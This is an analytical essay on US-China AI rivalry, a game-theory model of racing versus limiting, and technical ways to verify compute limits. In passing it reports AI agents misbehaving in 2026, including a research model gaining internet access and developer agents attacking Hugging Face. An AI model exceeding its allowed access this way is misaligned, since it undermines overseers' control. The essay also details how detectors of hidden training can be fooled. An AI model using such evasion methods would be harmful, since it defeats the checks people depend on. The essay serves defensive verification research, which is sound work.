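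News agencies disagree about what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, has him opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report of the same speech, has him opposing "globalist" regulation. The first wording would rule out almost any limit worth having, but under the second he could still sign something with Xi. "Globalist" fits better with his UN speech, in which he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. It also fits the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in this account, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". But in both versions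 of the speech he also opposed any attempt to control or stifle the technology, so neither amounts to an offer.

### Bessent's case for the lead

Bessent runs the AI talks with China and is also one of the administration's strongest advocates of staying ahead. In a June speech, he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). After Shenzhen he told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

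He also thinks China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, from May, he doubts there would be any talks if China were winning. He said the United States would write its own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". His claim about the lead is hard to test because China has never been ahead. Stating it to China also gives Beijing a reason to put off serious negotiation until it has caught up.

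Bessent's speech of 10 November shows what the administration would accept now. He offered exchanges on testing and warnings about incidents, but no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Before the New York talks, Gewirtz and Sheehan had reached much the same view in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026). They thought neither country was ready to slow down, though the two had plenty to discuss.

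### Congress and the voters

Congress has mostly pushed for tougher treatment of China. The House passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to Chinese companies that rent American chips over the internet. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) also describes Senate bills that would let Congress review chip licences, make the Commerce Department track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. Such laws would leave a president with less to offer Beijing. A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

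Many members of Congress are nevertheless willing to regulate American companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme. But senators who want safety rules at home won't necessarily vote for a treaty. Hawley had also introduced a bill to cut off AI research cooperation with China, which could have made joint work on verification illegal.

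The public is more cautious than the administration. In a Gallup survey from mid-2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. The Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Both polls predate the break-ins of 2026, and neither question was about a treaty that would bind both countries. Voters who want stricter rules for chatbots could still oppose such a treaty because they distrust Beijing.

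Local politics may slow American AI even without a treaty. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* reports that state lawmakers are proposing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. This would be the worst kind of slowdown for Washington, because China would give nothing in return.

### Companies that want their rivals to slow down too

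*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) describes the most detailed plan, from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Outside evaluators would have offices, badges and laptops inside each company, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to providing. Democratic governments would help companies coordinate, then try to bring in authoritarian governments. Amodei admitted that this would be difficult with China. OpenAI said it would support international ways of deciding when development should "slow or stop". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that he meant progress that was rapid but slower than it could have been.

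Eleven days later Altman and Amodei took the argument to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio told its members they faced a threat that none of them would choose and "none can contain alone". Altman said competing countries had cooperated on powerful technologies before. He also denied that OpenAI was stuck in a race, saying, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past." Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling AI.

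Experts and former government evaluators in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies wanted public favour and a say in the terms of their own oversight. Amodei did tell the Security Council that Anthropic had the industry's best safety record, and both companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace. They could also meet expensive safety rules more easily than smaller competitors could. None of this shows that their warnings are wrong, and letting outsiders work inside the company is a real concession.

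Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects a coordinated slowdown. He argues that customers won't use agents that disobey them, so companies already have an incentive to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Meta delayed its agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking other companies to wait. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, says a company with an unsafe product should pause, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". Market pressure probably works for faults that customers notice, but it is much weaker for a model that behaves well with customers and badly elsewhere, or one that a company uses only for its own research.

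OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that one developer can stop. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Altman spoke to the Security Council during that second pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. So stopping is technically easy. But OpenAI chose the timing itself, and eleven days is short compared with its lead of months over the best Chinese open-weight models. It is much less certain that OpenAI would stop for a year while others carried on. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks competing incentives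 within the industry could make a slowdown unlikely.

### The race as a game with numbers

A simple game shows why two governments might race even though both would prefer to stop. Each government chooses once whether to limit its most advanced AI or race, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that country.

| | China limits | China races |
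|---|---|---|
| US limits | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| US races | US 4, China 0 | 1 each |

A race also carries a probability p of a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 10. This reduces both expected payoffs by 10p in every case except the one where both sides limit.

If the other side limits, a government gets 3 by limiting and 4 − 10p by racing, so limiting is better once p exceeds 0.1. If the other side races, the government gets −10p by limiting and 1 − 10p by racing. Racing is then better by 1 at every p, because limiting alone doesn't reduce the risk of disaster.

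Below a risk of 0.1, the governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if they had both limited. Above 0.1, they face an assurance game, in which both limiting and both racing are stable outcomes because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Both governments prefer that both limit, but each will still race if it expects the other to.

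The amount of assurance a government needs depends on the risk. If q is the probability that the other side will limit, the average payoffs are:

- from limiting: 3q − 10p(1 − q)
- from racing: 3q + 1 − 10p

Limiting is better when q is greater than 1 ÷ (10p).

| Risk p | Both limit | Race alone | Limit alone | Both race | How likely the other side must be to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Even certainty is not enough |
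| 0.1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 | Certain, and then it is a tie |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | More than 50% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −2 | More than 33% |
| 0.5 | 3 | −1 | −5 | −4 | More than 20% |

Talks could therefore help in two ways. Scientists could bring the governments' estimates of p closer to the truth, and verification could raise q.

Nobody knows the real p. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10% or more. Those answers fall on both sides of the game's 10% threshold. Much of the argument about racing is about the stakes that set this threshold, which is the extra gain from racing alone, 4 − 3, divided by the cost of disaster. If the disaster is extinction and costs 1,000 rather than 10, limiting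 is the better reply to a limit once the risk exceeds 0.1%. Bessent's "nothing else would matter" is a claim about the gain from racing alone. If winning alone is worth 20 rather than 4 and disaster still costs 10, racing is better at any risk.

### Different beliefs, a lead and a chance of getting caught

Suppose Washington puts the risk at 0.05 and Beijing puts it at 0.3. Washington then races whatever Beijing does. Beijing can see this and races too, because it expects −2 from racing and −3 from holding back. Washington expects 0.5 from this outcome, although each country would expect 3 from a limit. An enforceable agreement would help both, but Washington expects 3.5 if it races while China keeps to the limit. It would therefore be tempted to break the agreement, so China is the country that needs strict inspections.

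A lead also changes the result. Suppose the leader expects a payoff of 5 from racing alone and 2 if both race, while the follower expects only 3.5 from racing alone because it has to catch up first. If the other side limits, the leader prefers to limit too only when the risk is above 0.2, while the follower prefers to do so above 0.05. At a risk of 0.15, the leader would race even if it were sure that the follower would stop. Negotiators could fix this by letting the leader keep some of its advantage. If mutual limits gave the leader 3.75 and the follower 2.25, each would prefer to limit at that risk if the other did. China might resent such terms, but Washington would be less likely to accept a ceiling that let China catch up completely.

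Finally, suppose that a government that breaks a limit is caught with probability d, early enough for the other side to resume racing. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3d − 10p on average. Even a government that sees no risk of disaster does better by complying if d is above one-third, which supports Dulles's view in 1958 that monitoring need not be perfect. But the threshold rises with the value of winning alone, and reaches 89% if that value is 20.

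### What the game leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that the risk stays the same when one side stops. If two racers create a risk of 0.3 but one alone creates 0.15, a government whose rival races gets −1.5 by limiting and −2 by racing, so restraint is sensible even without an agreement. This might be the case if developers are careless because they are competing, and it gives the leader a particular reason to slow down.

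This calculation also leaves out companies. A company that would collect the whole prize but bear only a fifth of the losses from a disaster would keep racing until the risk of disaster reached 0.5, well past the point where its government wanted to stop. The government would have to impose the limit by law, against lobbying from some of the country's richest firms.

Third countries also matter, because if another country races, the disaster can happen even when the United States and China both limit. If the risk is as high as before, racing is again better by 1 at every p. In practice the risk would probably be lower, because few countries can get enough advanced chips to compete. A two-country agreement could be a start, but it would soon need to cover every other serious developer.

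Real governments also make this choice repeatedly. They can begin with a small limit, watch what the other side does and respond, which makes cooperation easier. That advantage disappears if one discovery could decide the race before the other side has time to react. Neither government is a single player, either. In November, for example, Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly on chip restrictions.

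### The argument that a limit would hand China the lead

If both countries agreed to stop at today's level of AI, American companies would probably have to comply, because their employees talk to journalists and their shareholders can sue. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A Chinese researcher who exposed a secret state project would risk prison. An American violation would therefore be more likely to become public than a Chinese one.

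Meanwhile Chinese engineers would keep improving their chips, and better methods would reduce the amount of computing a secret project needed. China might have a finished system by the time Washington discovered the breach. If that system could disable American networks or weapons, resuming the race would achieve nothing, and the United States would have given up its lead for a promise it couldn't enforce.

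This is a very good argument against an unverified freeze, but a weaker one against a limit with inspections, under which American developers would keep their chips, their staff and the right to resume if China cheated. It also assumes the lead is worth having.

### The argument that a lead gives no safety

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to pause development and work on control. A country six months ahead can pause for nearly six months and still finish first. But people who argue for racing treat every lost month as a danger, and by that reasoning there is never a good time to pause. If the extra months are not enough to learn how to control a superintelligence, the United States will have an uncontrollable system before China does.

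The payoff of 4 for racing alone assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If nobody can control it, the winner does not get the 4, and the payoff is no more than −10p, which is worse than 3 at any level of risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support, because the American lead did not protect an American company from an American developer's agents.

The weak point is the word "nobody". People could still stop the systems that misbehaved in 2026, and OpenAI tightened its containment within weeks. Bessent's position makes sense if control is difficult but possible, because a lead gives time to work on it, but not if control is impossible with anything like current methods. Neither government knows which is true, so the safest course is probably to protect the lead while building the verification that would let both sides stop, but the administration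 is only protecting the lead.

### Whether chip controls buy anything

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best that Chinese companies may buy, and they need a licence to buy it. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department added a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need additional licences, because American officials think those countries are more likely to let chips reach forbidden buyers.

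The chip controls could serve as a bargaining tool because China wants them gone. Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests at the September summit. The controls also make it harder for China to race, which should make a joint limit more attractive to it. They have not stopped the talks, as the Shenzhen summit showed.

There is also evidence that the controls damage trust. Chinese officials objected to them at Geneva in 2024. According to Tang, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed some controls to avoid a "blow up" with China, so at least one side's leader thinks they could wreck the relationship. Analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the latest controls would test the relationship. In the game, this damage lowers q, a government's estimate of the chance that the other side will limit. At a risk of 0.2, limiting is a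 government's best choice only if q is above 50%. If new controls cut Beijing's estimate from 60% to 40%, its best choice changes from limiting to racing.

The leverage may also be shrinking. Lawder and Chiacu report that Bessent told CNBC Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because China was building its own, though he thought China's chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls will remain useful in a negotiation for years, but less so each year.

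So far Washington has not used its chip export controls to get a limit on superintelligence. Neither government has announced any exchange of chips for safety commitments, and American officials mostly justify the controls as a way to stay ahead. China could not satisfy that aim by accepting inspections, since it would have to agree to stay behind. A usable offer would name a condition that China could meet. For example, Washington could license more chips for Chinese data centres that admit inspectors, and stop deliveries if the inspectors lost access. Because this would give China more computing power, the inspections would have to be effective.

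## Checking declared data centres and training runs

Inspectors visiting a data centre could count the servers and read the electricity meters, but they could not see what the chips were computing. A declared site is a data centre that a state has reported under an agreement and opened to checks. To check one, inspectors need reliable records from machines owned by a party that may be cheating. They also cannot take a copy of the model, because neither government would agree to that.

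*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 specialists and splits verification into four questions. These are whether a site did the computing it declared, whether that computing followed the rules, whether the site did anything else, and whether there are undeclared sites. A cheater will exploit the weakest check, so one bad check can undermine the other three. Even perfect checks at declared sites would not find undeclared ones.

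### A register of chips

Most later work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The paper compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to find out which the owner is making.

The plan needs a register of advanced AI chips. Only a few factories make them, so an agreement could list every chip as it leaves the factory and record each later sale. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the register and ask their owners to produce them. They would check each chip's serial number (which manufacturers often burn into the chip) against the register, read the chip's log of its work, and look for physical signs of tampering. An owner who didn't want foreign inspectors in the building could remove the server's storage drives and send the server to a neutral inspection site.

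Inspectors don't have to see every chip. A big training run uses thousands, and they need to find only one that took part. Shavit calculated how many chips they would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching an illegal run within a month of its end. These figures are for an owner with 100,000 H100s, each of which records its work once every ten days on average:

| Limit on a training run (operations) | Chips to inspect each year |
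|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 |
| 10²⁵ | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 |

The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit, because inspectors would rarely find a chip that had recorded its work just after the run crossed the limit. To check the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty, they would need to examine about 7,600 chips a year. Checking a low limit therefore requires examining many more chips than checking a high one.

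Shavit estimated that catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors checking a thousand chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. But Shavit assumed there were ten million chips worldwide, and the total has probably passed that. Baker and colleagues cite a figure showing that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023. Even several times as many inspectors would cost very little compared with the data centres they checked. Older chips are a bigger problem, because manufacturers sold them before anyone kept a register and many lack the features that the next step needs.

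### Making the chips keep records

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers spread its weights over many. Under Shavit's plan, each chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, would freeze the chip for an instant at random moments and copy the piece of the model in its memory. The timing would be random so that the owner couldn't swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The owner would keep the copy, and the inspectors would get only its hash, a short string of characters computed from it. Any change to the copy changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the copy from the hash.

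When inspectors find a hash of part of a model's weights on a chip, they ask for the training run that produced those weights, and the owner has to supply the data, the settings and the intermediate weights. The hash fixes the weights the owner has to account for. Part of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, so it would be extremely hard to invent another plausible run that ended in exactly those weights.

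All this depends on the chip's records being accurate. Leading AI chips already have some of the necessary features. Secure boot is supposed to let a chip run only approved firmware, and confidential computing lets it run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. This is encouraging, but all three organisations wanted the pilot to succeed.

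A government that wanted to cheat would be a much tougher opponent. Baker and colleagues recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that held a high certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such hardware made by Intel and a competitor. Chinese inspectors would have to trust chips that an American company designed, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. If a design turned out to have a security flaw, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

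Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its defences, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. Other uses of AI chips, such as climate modelling, are a harder problem because Shavit found no simple way for the firmware to distinguish them from training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and inspectors could not use the records to check what those chips were doing.

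### Re-running one segment in a hundred

Once inspectors have the developer's log, they need to check whether it is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, and even an honest run would end with different weights, because tiny rounding differences between machines add up over months. A short stretch of training is much easier to reproduce, so the developer divides the run into segments, saves the weights at both ends of each, lists the data used in between, and gives inspectors a hash of everything. The inspectors then choose some segments, repeat them, and check whether they get roughly the same weights.

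If an inspector re-runs a random 1% of the segments, each false segment has a 99% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all of 100 false segments is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the inspector has about a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 500 false segments, that chance rises above 99%.

| Share re-run | 10 false segments | 100 false segments | 500 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
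| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The log covers all the computing. If the site trained a second model and logged none of it, an inspector could repeat every segment in the log and find nothing wrong.
- The developer hands over the hashes before learning which segments the inspector will choose.
- A re-run always exposes a false segment and never condemns an honest one. If it exposed only half of the false ones, the chances at 1% would fall from 63% to 39%, and from above 99% to 92%.

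A developer could hide extra training in a single segment by claiming that a few hundred steps had moved the weights as far as several thousand really did. Random selection would probably miss this, because the inspector would pick that segment only 1% of the time. Inspectors should therefore always repeat the segments in which the weights moved furthest, in addition to the random ones.

Either government could easily afford to repeat 1% of a training run. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that means 10²⁴ operations, or about a month's work for 1,000 H100s. At Baker and colleagues' figure of $30,000 a chip, those would cost $30 million.

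Two recent prototypes show how far the method has progressed. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of small network, some honestly and some with corrupted data, sabotaged updates or invented records. They first tried to detect cheating from statistics that the trainer submitted, without repeating any of the training. These statistical tests caught strong sabotage, but none could distinguish an honest run from a forgery that replayed genuine statistics, whereas re-running segments of the training could. The full system wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network. At the highest rate, about one honest run in 23 would lead to a false accusation, which could wreck an agreement between rivals. The networks had at most 500,000 parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would be at least two million times larger.

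Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, got closer to a realistic scale, with language models of up to two billion parameters. Their system records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of updates while training continues. It almost always detected changes to the training data large enough to corrupt a model, and it added at most 19% to the time of a two-billion-parameter run on two chips. But part of the checking software runs on the trainer's own computer, and the system is secure only if the trainer can't forge or alter that part. This may be a safe assumption for a student trying to top a leaderboard, but a state intelligence agency would be far more likely to succeed in tampering with the software.

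Both teams were trying to stop researchers from faking results, not to design arms control. Their work shows that checking a log by sampling is practical on small models and that the arithmetic is sound. It doesn't show that anyone could trust a log from a rival's data centre to be complete.

### Looking for computing that is missing from the log

An inspector can look for unlogged work by comparing the work a site has logged with the most its chips could have done. If a site has 100,000 chips and the logged work accounts for 95% of their capacity over a year, the remaining capacity may have been idle, awaiting repairs or used to train something secret. At a realistic speed, the missing 5% is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 60 times MIRI's ceiling. Baker and colleagues would narrow the gap by using sensors to measure electricity use, then checking whether the declared work should have needed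 that much power and time. They expect the estimates to stay imprecise, so this method suits a high limit better than a low one.

Power can also reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Each step of training ends with an update to the weights, which mostly moves data around, so the chip draws less power for a moment. A chip that is only answering questions never does this. Three experiments from 2026 used such patterns:

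- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own readings. They collected 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 in which a model was only being used and 19 that had nothing to do with machine learning.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe round the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. They then made 680 more in which they tried to disguise training.
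- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe for 23.4 hours. Instead of teaching the detector what cheating looks like, Kimpson taught it the approved work and had it raise an alarm at anything else.

| Experiment | Main result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98% accuracy, across nine types of chip | Caught 43% of training in the hardest disguise |
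| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on undisguised work | Caught 48–88% in the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training and all 188 hidden episodes | Caught none of one disguise after contamination of the reference recording |

The disguise that worked best in the first two experiments trains only a small set of extra weights and mixes this training with ordinary question-answering. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote their extra rule specifically to catch it, so the improved figure is a poor guide to how well they would detect a disguise they hadn't anticipated. But the disguises they tested slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even an undetected cheat would need more chips or more time, and both make other checks more likely to succeed. Readings from the chip itself are easier to collect than those from a probe, but the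 owner controls the software that reports them and could replay readings recorded during innocent work.

Kimpson's detector usually reacted within three seconds, but it needs a clean recording of approved work for comparison. When Kimpson inserted 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of the recording that sets the alarm threshold, the detector missed every window of one kind of hidden training. A simple test wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the detector raised no extra alarms and still recognised ordinary training. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips themselves while making the recording.

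The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work on one chip. At that rate, inspectors at a site with 100,000 chips would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could ignore alarms from only a few chips, since a large training run would involve thousands at once, but nobody has yet shown how well this works.

These methods are most useful at a site whose owner has promised not to train models at all. Where some training is legal, they can't distinguish a permitted run from a prohibited one. Reinforcement learning may also be hard to detect, because a model attempting tasks probably looks much like one serving customers.

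### Watching the cables

Network taps copy or fingerprint data passing through a cable. Taps between individual chips would cover much of the computation, but Baker and colleagues warn that the fastest links use proprietary hardware, which manufacturers would have to redesign. Taps on the cables that enter and leave the building are much easier to fit.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device of the second kind, designed for sites with 100,000 chips or more. It computes a hash of all the data going in or out and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of everything sent, so the owner can confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes. The device also scrambles the timing of messages and rewrites their technical headers, where either side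 might hide information. Later, the inspectors name some hashes and the owner sends the original data to a secure facility for checking. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

A tap at the boundary doesn't stop a company from secretly training a model, but it makes the model hard to smuggle out through the monitored cable, because a trillion-parameter model occupies a terabyte or more. This protection is incomplete for superintelligence, because a hidden model could do research inside the building and somebody could memorise the answer and leave. Guards would also have to make sure there were no other cables, radios or storage drives. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

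### A building that both sides guard

Somebody still has to open the log and repeat the chosen segments, which means handling the actual model. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and secure together. The developer sends in the encrypted files, and a computer confirms that they match the earlier hashes, repeats the training segments and runs any agreed tests on the model. Neither country's staff see the files, and only the result leaves the centre.

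Baker and colleagues explain how two governments that distrust each other might share an inspection site. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, because it has to trust the answer. The inspected side controls the doors and cables, searches people as they leave, and may surround the room with metal to block radio signals. It lets out only a very short message, such as "pass" or "fail".

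A one-word verdict protects secrets well but doesn't show why a check failed. A re-run could fail because of fraud, a faulty chip or a mistake in the log, and human experts might need to look at the details to find out which. Harack and colleagues suggest calling people in only for ambiguous cases. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what those people could see, because that would be hard to negotiate during a dispute.

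### Asking the staff

Employees can reveal things that technical monitoring misses, and many people work on each large model. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, with a short list of agreed questions so that nobody gives away trade secrets by accident. Companies could also show staff what they had told the inspectors, so that an engineer would notice a false claim.

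Interviews need no new technology and could begin almost immediately. They can also help expose attempts to defeat the other checks, because somebody has to tamper with the sensor or write the fake log. But a government could give the secret work to a small, loyal group, and Chinese employees would risk much more than Americans by talking. As AI takes over more of the research, there will also be fewer people to interview.

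### What each check gives away

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that shows one country that another is following the rules, while both keep their most important secrets. In practice, stronger checks usually expose more:

| Method | What it can prove | What the other side may learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and site visits | Where the chips are | Computing capacity and site layout | Could start now for new chips |
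| Records built into chips | Which model a chip worked on | Little, if the hashes are secure | Years away for rivals |
| Re-running segments | That logged training took place | The whole model, if security fails | Works on small models |
| Power sensors | Roughly how much work, and what kind | Possibly details of the model | Works on single chips |
| Taps at the boundary | What data went in and out | How much traffic, and when | Design only |
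| Neutral data centre | That a model and its log follow the rules | Everything inside, if security fails | Neither designed in full nor built |
| Staff interviews | Whether people's accounts agree | Who works on what | Could start now |

Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical signals to work out a neural network's design and even its weights, so sensors meant to catch cheating could also be used to steal models. One solution is to analyse the readings on the spot and send out only an alarm, but the owner would then have to trust the device, and the inspectors would have to trust that nobody had replaced it.

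Military work makes inspections harder. An army may use the same chips for intelligence analysis as a company uses for training, and neither government would let the other inspect its intelligence work. But exempting military sites would create an obvious place to hide a prohibited training run. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping ordinary AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it. For armed forces, they raise the possibility of data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors would examine and seal before the army moved them to secret locations. The seals and monitoring would have to keep working with no inspector nearby, which would be difficult.

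The risks of disclosure would differ for the two countries. American developers have the stronger models and so have more to lose from a leak, while China might worry more about giving the United States a list of its data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so a list of buildings need not be an obstacle. The models are much more sensitive. Hashes and sampling let inspectors check a great deal while seeing very little, an advantage that test-ban negotiators didn't have when they argued over site visits in the 1960s.

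### How long it would take

Estimates of how long it would take to build verification tools range from months to several years, mainly because they cover different systems. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers have to design them and then replace enough old chips. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that a full system for checking rules on data-centre computing was not yet possible, but would be after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years".

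Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal verification methods were not yet technically feasible. They argue that governments could often compensate in the meantime by allowing more physical access, such as inspections of data centres. This is true but politically awkward, since the most intrusive inspections would come at the start, when trust is lowest. Baker and colleagues give no date for a complete verification system, and they expect determined cheats to get round the technical methods until there is much more research and testing.

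The longer estimates seem more realistic for a binding limit. Engineers can build a sensor in months, but each government would want its own intelligence services to spend a long time trying to fool it. The experiments of 2026 are progress, but they involved single chips or small models, and none tested a whole data centre against a skilled opponent. The five years in Harack and colleagues' estimate also begin only when governments make a serious effort, and neither Washington nor Beijing has announced one.

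### What the two governments could start now

On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses how to turn broad safety goals into claims that someone can check, and how to do the research so that both countries trust the result. The researchers say the methods vary in maturity and need testing with public authorities and companies. The paper gives the two governments a common starting point.

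The easiest project would be to repeat the power experiments on both countries' hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, and the models they tested included Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese researchers could run the same models on Huawei chips, and each team could invent ways to disguise workloads for the other to detect. Since the models are public, neither side would reveal much about AI. Each side might learn something about the other's chips, so the governments should start with older ones.

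They could also agree on a format for training logs, including how to count operations and how large a segment should be. This would not require officials to accept any limit, but without a common format inspectors would have nothing to compare. Harack and colleagues recommend that states improve their tracking of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and protect space for academics to discuss verification. American lawmakers would have to make sure that restrictions on research with China allowed these discussions.

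A more ambitious step would be a small neutral cluster in a third country, such as Singapore. Each government would send the log of a modest training run with some segments falsified, and the other would try to find them. Baker and colleagues similarly want outsiders to attack proposed verification systems. The teams should publish how often they missed false segments and how often they flagged an honest run as false. Negotiators will need both rates to decide how much cheating a treaty could tolerate.

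## Detecting computing that has not been declared

A government that meant to break a limit would probably do it in a data centre it had not declared. Inspectors at a declared site can check the owner's claims about it, but to rule out a hidden programme they would have to establish that nothing forbidden is happening anywhere in a country the size of China or the United States. Nobody can do that with certainty.

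Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a limit into three jobs: preventing the use of declared chips in ways that break the rules, registering new chips as they leave the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the limit gets lower, because a small data centre looks much like any other building. If the factories are under control, though, the search has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts.

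### What outsiders could see

Chips are the easiest component to trace through records, because TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the special memory that sits beside them. A data centre also needs transformers and cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest collecting suppliers' records, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds customs data. If a company had bought enough chillers for 20,000 chips but declared only 2,000, inspectors would have a reason to ask questions, though this wouldn't be proof, since hospitals and supermarkets buy chillers too.

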